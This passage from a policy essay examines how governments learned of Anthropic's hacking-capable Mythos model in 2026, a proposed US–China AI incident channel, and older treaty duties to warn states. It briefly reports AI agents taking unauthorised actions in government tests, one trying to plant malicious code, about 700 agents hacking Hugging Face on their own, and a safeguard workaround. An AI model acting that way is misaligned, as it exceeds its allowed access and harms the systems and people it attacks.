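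Anthropic had also briefed the American government before the announcement, including the Commerce Department, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and other senior officials, according to The Next Web. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, received access to the model, although it is unclear when.

Britain probably knew as well. The law firm Stephenson Harwood describes the AI Security Institute's access as early, and the institute published its results about a week after the announcement, which would have been fast if testing had begun only then. The system card lists unnamed "government organizations" among the outside testers. None of these accounts states when British testing began.

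It is also not publicly known whether American officials warned any other government. Under any treaty modelled on Espoo, they would naturally have been the ones to notify other states, since the United States was the source state. Anthropic's announcement mentions discussions about Mythos only with US officials.

### How other governments reacted

Financial authorities were the first to respond. On the day of the announcement, the US Treasury held a meeting in Washington to make sure large banks understood the risk, according to RTÉ. British regulators began urgent talks with the country's cybersecurity centre and planned to brief banks, insurers and exchanges within two weeks, according to Business Today (2026). The Bank of Canada met with Canada's main lenders.

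Other governments had less information. By 22 April the European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times but had no access to the model, because they could not agree on how to share it, according to *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times article carried by the Miami Herald. The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency met Anthropic employees in San Francisco. The European Central Bank quietly questioned banks about their defences. Many Chinese banks and government agencies run software in which Mythos had found flaws, but China's embassy in Washington said that China was not familiar with the specifics.

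Three Indian payment companies also pressed for early access to Mythos to test their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Anthropic told the New York Times that it had been bombarded with calls, and that not everyone asking had the expertise to evaluate such a model safely. It later reportedly agreed to brief leading finance ministries and central banks, after a request from Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of an international body that monitors financial risks.

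A company therefore decided which governments learned more, and in what order. It may have decided sensibly, but a ministry it turned down had nowhere to appeal.

### The executive order

The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, traces President Trump's executive order of 2 June to the alarm over Mythos. Trump had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The request to developers was for 90 days of early access in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and is for up to 30 days in the final text.

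*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, requires officials to design a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to let the government examine such a model before they release it to other "trusted partners", and to work with officials to choose those partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches.

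The order does not mention foreign governments, and it may make warning them harder because developers are to hand over their models under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. The White House settled the details with the main companies in August but does not plan to publish them, and Fortune (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry do not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. The United States therefore has something close to a trigger for dangerous hacking ability, but other governments cannot tell when a model has met it.

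### Access for foreign governments

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking, while only a limited number of approved partners could use Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both for all customers. The government had reportedly acted because Amazon told it about a way around the safeguards, and RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, says the White House was worried about Chinese access. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

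The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then it had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The voluntary order gives a misleading picture of American practice, because the government was willing to impose mandatory controls when it thought a foreign rival might benefit.

While the controls were in force, leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in France. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that sharing the best models was in both sides' "mutual interest", The National (2026) reported. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The proposed scheme concerned use of the models and would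 not by itself oblige anyone to warn a country outside the group.

The EU's own arrangement took months. The Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic, according to PPC Land. It did not confirm until 10 September that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models. In August, the Commission had gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of such models, which may have strengthened its position.

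Anthropic refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Anthropic's reason is not public. At first only selected American organisations could use the model. A few weeks before the refusal, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. The institute had turned off some safeguards for the tests. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, but a human rejected the code.

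### The network of AI institutes

Governments could send warnings of this kind through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and seven other members launched in November 2024 to work together on testing advanced models. Its members employ people who can understand a technical warning, while a foreign ministry may have no such staff.

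Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the AI Security Institute's results mention the network. Membership did not bring access, since the EU was a member and was still negotiating with Anthropic long after the British tests.

The network would have three weaknesses as a channel for warnings. First, its members often see models only because companies let them, and an institute that passed on a company's secrets might not be shown the next model. Britain's exclusion from the Mythos 5.1 tests shows how easily that access can end. Second, China and most of the countries that run the vulnerable software were not founding members. Third, testing institutes do not run power grids or supervise banks, so each would need a quick way to alert the agencies in its own country that do. A short notice in an agreed format, which companies had permitted in advance, would address some of these weaknesses.

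### The Espoo steps and the Mythos release

The table sets the six steps of the Espoo procedure beside what happened in 2026.

| Espoo step | What happened with Mythos |
|---|---|
| Notify affected states before the decision | Anthropic briefed the US government, and probably the British one. Most others seem to have had no notice. |
| Affected states say whether they want to take part | No counterpart. Governments had to approach the company themselves. |
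| Supply the assessment | Anthropic published a detailed one, on the day it announced its decision. |
| Let the public in affected states comment | No counterpart. |
| Consult affected states | Several governments met Anthropic, but only after the announcement. |
| Announce the decision, with reasons | Anthropic did this publicly. |

Anthropic voluntarily published most of the information that such duties would require. Its system card discusses oversights in the company's own testing, which makes it more candid than many environmental assessments. But Anthropic gave most affected states no chance to influence the decision.

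Other governments might not have objected to limiting the release, because that was the cautious choice. They would more likely have contested the list of partners. All 11 named organisations were American, and a government consulted in March could have asked to add one of its own banks or software makers.

### Whether earlier notice would have helped with patching

Other governments could have had at most six weeks' notice, counting from the start of internal use. In practice they would have had less, because Anthropic needed part of that time to find out what the model could do.

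For widely used software, the notice would have achieved little, because the software's maintainers, not governments, have to repair its flaws. On 7 April, more than 99 per cent of the flaws that Mythos had found were still unpatched. Part of the delay arose because Anthropic had people confirm the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid swamping maintainers with unverified ones. Telling more foreign ministries would not have sped this up, although some might have lent engineers.

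Advance notice would have helped more with flaws that maintainers had already fixed. Mythos could also build attacks on known flaws that many users had not yet patched, which makes it more dangerous to leave updates uninstalled for months. A government warned in March could have told its agencies to install updates faster and to disconnect systems too old to update. The AI Security Institute gave organisations similar advice in April. But a government that has been warned may still act slowly. The American government knew before almost anyone, yet its executive order giving agencies 30 days to prioritise their defences came eight weeks after the announcement.

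For a third group of systems, notice was not enough. Many banks run their own decades-old software, which no outside maintainer will search for flaws. The owners of such systems needed the model itself, or help from someone who had it, because the model was the best tool for defending against the hazard it posed. This explains why the Commission and the Indian firms asked for access. The Espoo Convention would not have given them that access, since it entitles an affected state to information about a hazard.

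Governments had little time to prepare in any case. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was finalising a similar model. Even a few weeks of preparation would have been useful, mainly to governments with many outdated systems.

### Whether a warning would spread the danger

Many governments run hacking operations of their own, so warning all of them would help some of the attackers. How much it would help them depends on what the warning contains.

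A general notice could say that a new model finds serious flaws in all major operating systems and that similar models are likely to follow. An attacker could not do much with that information, and Anthropic made it public on 7 April anyway. Sending the notice earlier would have had some disadvantages, since spies would have learned which company to steal from and rival developers would have learned what was possible. Giving them a few weeks' head start seems tolerable.

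Details of an unpatched flaw are far more dangerous, and no government should send them to every other government. Carlini and colleagues published a cryptographic hash of each of several secret findings. A hash is a short code that reveals nothing about a document but lets anyone check later that the document is unchanged. A source state could attach hashes of the details to a general notice, so that sceptical governments could later confirm that it had told the truth. The International Law Commission's draft likewise lets a state withhold security secrets if it still describes the general risk.

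It is reasonable to notify every affected state but give only a few access to the model, because access carries the greatest risk. According to The Next Web, a small group of unauthorised users got into Mythos on the day it was announced, when only about 50 organisations were supposed to have it. The White House later opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120, partly because it feared misuse.

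The complaint that early warning favours allies is accurate for 2026, but no duty to notify applied then. Anthropic chose American partners and wrote that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. A duty owed to every affected state would have given the others at least the general notice. Patches also reduce the unfairness, because once a patch is released, a bank in Shanghai can install it as easily as a bank in New York.

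A government may not want to give notice at all, and this is the harder problem. American officials see China as a likely attacker and a lead in these models as a strategic advantage, so they have reasons to delay any warning and keep it vague. Even so, alarm over Mythos helped bring the American and Chinese governments to talks about AI.

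## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. It appears to be the first agreement between governments specifically about warning each other of such events. Ten weeks later, neither government seems to have announced that the channel is working, who staffs it or what would count as an incident.

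### From Geneva to the September summit

The two governments had held official talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the talks lapsed after Biden left office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) blames the choice of delegates, who were generalists without technical knowledge of frontier models or authority over them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* instead describes a mismatch in which American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials.

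President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society noted that Washington had issued no matching statement by June. However, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of starting talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank.

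The talks took about four months to arrange. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the first meeting to settle no more than basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Relations were also getting worse. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training their own models on the American models' outputs, a technique called distillation. China called the accusation groundless.

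On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit a few days later.

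### What each government announced

The White House published its account of the summit late on Friday 25 September, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which differ slightly.

| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
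|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to the White House, both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement does not use it. Both governments evidently mean the same technology, so the difference hardly matters in practice. It does show that they issued separate statements rather than signing one text, so they have no common document to consult if they later disagree about what they promised.

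The governments agreed to establish a channel, but neither statement obliges them to send anything through it or sets a deadline for a warning. Bessent had proposed a notification system, whereas "communication channel" would also describe a telephone line that each side uses only when it chooses. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other.

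At the same summit, the two governments agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). It is also unclear how the military arrangement would fit with the AI channel, although an AI incident could easily involve both.

### Whether the channel is working

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, as the Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and said the dialogue aimed to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

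By then, the public description of the trigger had changed twice. In Bessent's proposal it was an incident that could threaten national security, in the September statements it was any "incident", and in November it was a "serious" one. These may be loose descriptions of one unpublished definition, or there may be no definition yet.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. Xi urged the two governments to coordinate on AI safety and keep people in charge of the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The mood was warm, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according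 to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). This was the main AI result he reported, and the article contains no news of the incident channel. On 23 November the Brookings Institution held an online discussion of how the two countries were "moving forward" with the channel, advertised as *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

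The two governments may have made more progress than they have announced, such as exchanging telephone numbers and test messages. There are good reasons not to publish the details of a crisis line, but it is harder to justify keeping secret which incidents must be reported. AI companies will usually be the first to know of an incident, and they can't pass on the right information quickly if they don't know what their government has promised to report.

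### How the channel could be designed

Two publications from IAPS contain the most detailed public designs. Elmgren and Koh wrote theirs between the May and September summits and call it provisional. Their channel would be voluntary and would carry only technical facts about an incident. The governments would not use it to argue over blame, share intelligence or debate AI policy. They would hold routine exchanges so that the staff at each end knew each other before an emergency.

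Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a single event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Their three examples are a malfunctioning autonomous system, stolen model weights spreading around the world, and a hijacked AI system attacking critical infrastructure in several countries. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

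The definition's use of "endangers" improves on most domestic reporting laws, which apply only after harm occurs. But the definition would probably not have covered Mythos before Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, because nothing had malfunctioned and nobody was known to have misused it. A government could still mention a new dangerous capability in a routine exchange, but nothing in the channel's design would prompt it to.

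Elmgren and Koh also want to keep clearly hostile acts by either state out of the channel. This is sensible because neither government will report its own attack, and accusations would soon crowd out everything else. In the first hours of a cyberattack, however, officials seldom know whether it came from criminals, a runaway AI agent or a foreign military. The channel would be most useful during those hours, so both sides would have to use it before they knew whether the event should be excluded.

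In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents acting on their own hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, according to Lim and Kok. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, investigators in Beijing would have traced the attack to American computers and might well have suspected the American government. An early message explaining that a company had lost control of its agents would have served both countries.

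The second IAPS publication is Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which proposes a standing body with four functions:

1. Develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
2. Exchange information routinely on risks, incidents and domestic rules.
3. Set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents.
4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

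Unlike a hotline alone, the fourth function would let a government that received a vague or late warning raise it at the next meeting, where officials could also correct a procedure that had failed. Godek and Elmgren would include military and civilian groups, along with people from industry. Elmgren and Koh, by contrast, would house the channel in civilian agencies because they expect political shocks to disrupt military contacts first.

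### Who would send and receive the warnings

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could lead on the American side, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with the main developers. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry could lead with help from the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Alternatively, the Cyberspace Administration could lead, which would connect the Americans to technical experts sooner.

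Each of these pairings combines diplomats who can talk to foreigners with specialists who can understand the message. Asia Society doubts that either government has organized its own side well enough. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who know most about testing models have little power and those with power know little about the models. CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its test results. In China, several agencies have a claim to the subject, but none has clear authority to evaluate frontier models.

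The Treasury has led the American side of the talks, though IAPS does not suggest it as a host. Bessent is close to the president, which helps in negotiations, but he has a small staff and his department has usually had little to do with AI. It would be an odd place for a duty officer who has to understand a message about stolen model weights at any hour.

The gap may matter less for receiving a warning than Asia Society suggests, because an official only needs to understand the message roughly and know whom to call. Sending a warning is harder because someone must have permission to tell a rival government, within hours, about an embarrassing failure at an American or Chinese company. If the president's office has to approve each warning, it will be late however good the technical staff are.

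### Earlier lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China already have hotlines for crises, but these have often failed. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the United States called a mistake. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the hotline between the two capitals went unanswered both times.

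A second line, the Defense Telephone Link, connects the two defence ministries, but officials need 48 hours' notice to arrange a call. Although China never formally suspended the line, it showed displeasure by not using it when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. It did the same in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States and an American fighter shot it down.

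Elmgren and Koh take this history as a reason to prefer civilian hosts, but it only partly supports that preference. The hotline that nobody answered in 1999 and 2001 connected political leaders, not armed forces. In all four cases the Chinese government was angry, or wanted to appear so, and talking to the Americans would have weakened that message. A civilian agency would have been under the same orders not to talk.

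The two governments may also want different things from their talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that in 2024 China seemed to treat the AI dialogue as one pillar of the wider relationship, while the United States treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk. If China still sees it that way, it has a reason to suspend the incident channel whenever relations deteriorate, which is when either government is most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

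Godek and Elmgren draw a more hopeful lesson from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which naval and air officers from both countries meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The agreement has lasted for nearly three decades, but China cancelled its meetings after Pelosi's visit and did not return until April 2024. The agreement also did not prevent the Hainan collision. This record suggests that regular talks between the two militaries can resume after a political crisis but may not be available during one.

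### Launch notices and risk reduction centres

The United States and the Soviet Union did better, at least with notices meant to prevent nuclear war. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, where staff exchange notices in set formats around the clock. A 1988 agreement required each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warhead would land.

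These launch notices have continued even when relations were very bad. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, but said it would keep giving notice of launches. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement did not cover that type of missile, but Russia sent a warning through the risk reduction centre anyway, about 30 minutes before the launch according to the Kremlin.

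China has accepted similar arrangements. It signed a launch notification agreement with Russia in 2009, and it gave the United States some advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024. Its failure to answer the telephone in a crisis is therefore not evidence that it objects to notification itself.

Launch notices work for reasons that would only partly apply to an AI channel. Sending a notice directly benefits the sender, because an unannounced missile might look like the start of a war. The launch is planned, so officials can fill in the form days ahead. The other side's satellites can detect the launch, so the sender has little to hide and a false notice would soon be exposed. The recipient doesn't have to reply, and staff send notices so routinely that nobody has to decide whether a particular one is a concession.

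An AI incident is usually unplanned, often invisible from abroad and nearly always embarrassing. To report the theft of a model's weights, a government would have to reveal a secret that the other side might never discover. Missile launch notices are a closer precedent for incidents that the other country will notice anyway and could mistake for an attack, such as runaway agents breaking into its networks. A government has the same self-interest in explaining these incidents as it does in announcing a missile test. This suggests starting the channel with them and adding other kinds of incidents if it works.

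Even when a government receives a notice, it may not reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket to study the northern lights, weeks after telling Russia about the plan. The message never reached the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible American missile. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before they worked out that the rocket was heading away from Russia. For AI, the people who need the notice might work at a bank, a power company or a cloud provider, which are further removed from the foreign ministry than radar crews are.

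The State Department already runs the American end of the nuclear centre, with a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. Elmgren and Koh draw on this precedent to suggest an AI equivalent with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

Two days before Bessent proposed the notification system, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly caused a confrontation between the two countries. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to that intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

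Schuler (2026) recounts the error from CNN's reporting in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship*. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the answer into the standard format for intelligence reports, which apparently made it look like any other report.

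American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

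All the evidence for the case comes from four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which is responsible for the region, did not immediately respond, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) in the Straits Times. Other outlets repeat CNN's reporting without independently confirming it. The account is fairly credible because the four sources agree on the main events, though "almost started a war" is one person's judgement. Nothing public connects the case to Bessent's proposal, despite the timing.

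It is also a difficult case for the proposed channel. The Americans could not have warned China of an AI incident while they believed the report, and once they learned it was false, they called off the boarding and the danger was over. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, the chatbot's mistake endangered life but may not have called for a large-scale response. The people who knew about it were in the military, outside the civilian agencies that would run the channel.

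The channel could have been useful in two other ways. If troops had boarded the ship and found ordinary cargo, an immediate explanation might have persuaded China that the boarding was a mistake rather than a deliberate seizure. American officials could also have asked China about the cargo beforehand. They might not have trusted the answer, and a real smuggler would have had time to throw the evidence overboard, but a denial backed by documents could have led them to recheck their source sooner.

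The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced after Shenzhen would not have prevented the mistake either. Humans were involved at every stage, since an analyst asked the question, officers planned the operation and officials stopped it. They nearly acted wrongly because they believed what the AI had written, and a rule that a person must make the final decision would not have changed that.

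### Who defines an incident

The American government has set political limits on the channel from the start. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Trump took the same position in Shenzhen, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

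The channel includes two countries and requires neither to report anything, so Kratsios's objection applies less to its current form than to what it might become. Elmgren and Koh would leave it open to more participants later. Other governments have an interest in it because an incident in San Francisco or Hangzhou could harm them too, but neither the United States nor China has promised to tell anyone else what it learns through the channel.

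Chinese officials have said little in public about how they would define an incident. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points to the growing number of incidents involving frontier models and argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China regards America's "zero sum" view of the competition as the main obstacle.

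China has some reason to be wary. Bessent proposed a system for incidents that threaten national security less than two weeks after American agencies accused Chinese firms of copying models. If the United States could call distillation an incident, it could use the channel to deliver complaints. American officials may worry that China would ask for technical details of American models in the name of safety. They may also fear that China will demand concessions merely for taking part, as it has with earlier bilateral arrangements. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection against such demands is for both governments to feel roughly equally threatened, and they have seen signs of this since Mythos.

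A short list of events agreed in advance would ease both sides' worries better than a general definition. It could include criminals stealing a frontier model's weights, and AI agents escaping a company's control and entering foreign networks. Each government would know what it might have to disclose, and neither could stretch the list to cover trade disputes.

Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, argues that the channel can work without trust because it requires only that both sides recognise shared vulnerabilities. He told Lim and Kok that named points of contact and agreed categories of incident would help each side establish the facts and the other's intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, agreed that a notification mechanism would be easy to achieve but questioned whether the two governments would use it effectively. Lim and Kok also noted that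 the plan did not involve private companies, which is a serious gap because those companies hold most of the evidence.

The history of the earlier lines supports Harjani's doubt, but the missile notices suggest a remedy. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". A weekly test message would be an easy way to begin, and a missed reply would reveal a problem before either government had an emergency to report.

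## How the cases compare and whether the duties could carry over to AI

Neither the United States nor China has publicly promised to send anything through their new channel. Any duty a government has today to warn other states about an AI danger has to come from older law, which judges and diplomats developed for cross-border smoke, shared rivers and naval mines. Scholars disagree about how much of that law covers software.

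### Whether existing law covers AI

The main obstacle to applying these duties to AI is that the International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles, *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, cover only "physical consequences". Their commentary explains that the harm must follow from the activity's own physical quality, "in response to a natural law", and not from a later policy decision. A chemical plant meets this test because gas that leaks from it can drift across a border. An AI model is a file of numbers, and much of the harm people fear from it depends on how somebody uses it.

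Harm from criminals misusing a model would therefore probably fall outside the draft, much as the use of stockpiled weapons in a war does. The comparison isn't exact, because criminals, unlike states at war, aren't carrying out government policy. The draft fits better if an AI agent escapes its developer's control and damages a power station abroad, since no human decision comes between the activity and the damage. Even then, a government could argue that harm that travels as data is not a physical consequence.

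Customary law may be broader than the draft. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, argue that the no-harm rule and the *Corfu Channel* duty already apply to AI. They accept that the draft covers only physical effects, but say that state practice extends the no-harm rule to some other kinds of harm. Their examples are revenue lost when states draw a boundary, anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. These examples give little support for a rule about AI, because at least one of them, the anxiety, comes from a physical hazard. They also quote a special rapporteur who wrote in 1983 that nobody had meant to limit the topic to ecology, or to any other subcategory of "activities involving the physical uses of territory". His statement extends the rule beyond pollution but still assumes a physical use of territory.

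The *Corfu Channel* duty suits AI better because it has no such limit. But Coco and Dias think a state breaches it only when someone actually uses its territory to violate another state's rights. On that view, a government that kept quiet about a stolen model would have done nothing unlawful until somebody used the model against another country. In *Pulp Mills*, Uruguay breached its duty to notify even though no harm was proven, but that duty came from a treaty.

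Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle and the human right to life together oblige states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even though scientists don't agree on the odds. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires. If they are right, governments must supervise AI developers, which would help officials learn about dangers, but it would not follow that those officials must tell a foreign government.

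States have had a similar argument about cyberattacks, over whether a state must act when hackers it does not control use computers on its territory. Finland, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and several others say that this duty, known as due diligence, is binding. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, part of a legal guide from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, takes the same position, but lists Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada as states that have called it a voluntary norm. The United States and China, where the leading AI developers are, are not usually listed among the states that accept a binding duty.

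It is also unclear whether the cyber duty includes warning anyone. The duty mainly requires a state to stop an attack it knows about. The first Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber warfare, reports that its experts agreed the duty applies once an attack is under way but disagreed on whether it applies to an attack that is only expected. A state that cannot stop an attack could still warn the target, and Albania broke the law in *Corfu Channel* by failing to warn. But other governments would want to hear about a dangerous AI model well before an attack begins.

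One argument against making the duty binding is that breaches could lead to retaliation. When a state breaks an international obligation, the injured state may respond with countermeasures, acts that would otherwise be unlawful. *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence* argues that recognising a cyber duty might therefore harm security and stability. A binding duty to warn about AI would carry the same risk, because a hostile government could use a late notice as an excuse to retaliate. A treaty could reduce this risk by making consultation the only remedy for a missed notice.

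According to the legal journal Just Security, international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they let companies develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. The qualifier seems right, because a government that said nothing about a dangerous model before anyone had misused it would have a good defence under current law. A dependable duty would therefore need a new agreement.

### The cases side by side

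| | Espoo Convention | Early Notification Convention | International Health Regulations | Claude Mythos | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed project likely to cause significant harm abroad | A release that could be of "radiological safety significance" abroad | Two of four questions answered yes, or a listed disease | None | An undefined "incident" |
| Who notifies | Source state | Source state | State where the event occurs; others report what they find | The company, by choice | Either government |
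| Who is told | Affected states | Affected states and the IAEA | WHO | The US government and probably the British one | The other government |
| Deadline | Before the decision, and no later than the source state's own public | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment | None | None published |
| Outside detection | Easy, because construction is visible | Good once fallout crosses a border | Partial, through doctors, journalists and travellers | Almost none before the announcement | Depends on the incident |
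| Confidentiality | National law can protect secrets | The sender can restrict the details | WHO generally holds the notice back until certain conditions are met | The company decides | Unknown |
| Result | Better information, but the disputed projects went ahead | Prompt notice of Fukushima, none of the ruthenium | WHO found COVID-19 on a public website; South Africa reported Omicron and faced travel bans | Most governments learned from the announcement | No public sign that it is working |

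The wording of a deadline is a poor predictor of whether states give notice. "Forthwith" is the strictest of the deadlines, yet no state has reported the ruthenium release of 2017. It seems to matter more whether outsiders can detect an event and prove its source, as they could with Fukushima but not with the ruthenium.

### Who would be told, and who would know

The Espoo Convention assumes that a government can identify the neighbours at risk. A misused AI model can do harm wherever there is a network connection, so the source state has no obvious list of states to notify. Under the health regulations, states avoid this problem by sending every notice to WHO, but AI has no equivalent body. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that scientists at the 2024 Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed an international body to bring national AI safety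 authorities together. They wanted it to help develop safety rules and eventually audit them. An office that only received and forwarded notices would be much easier to set up.

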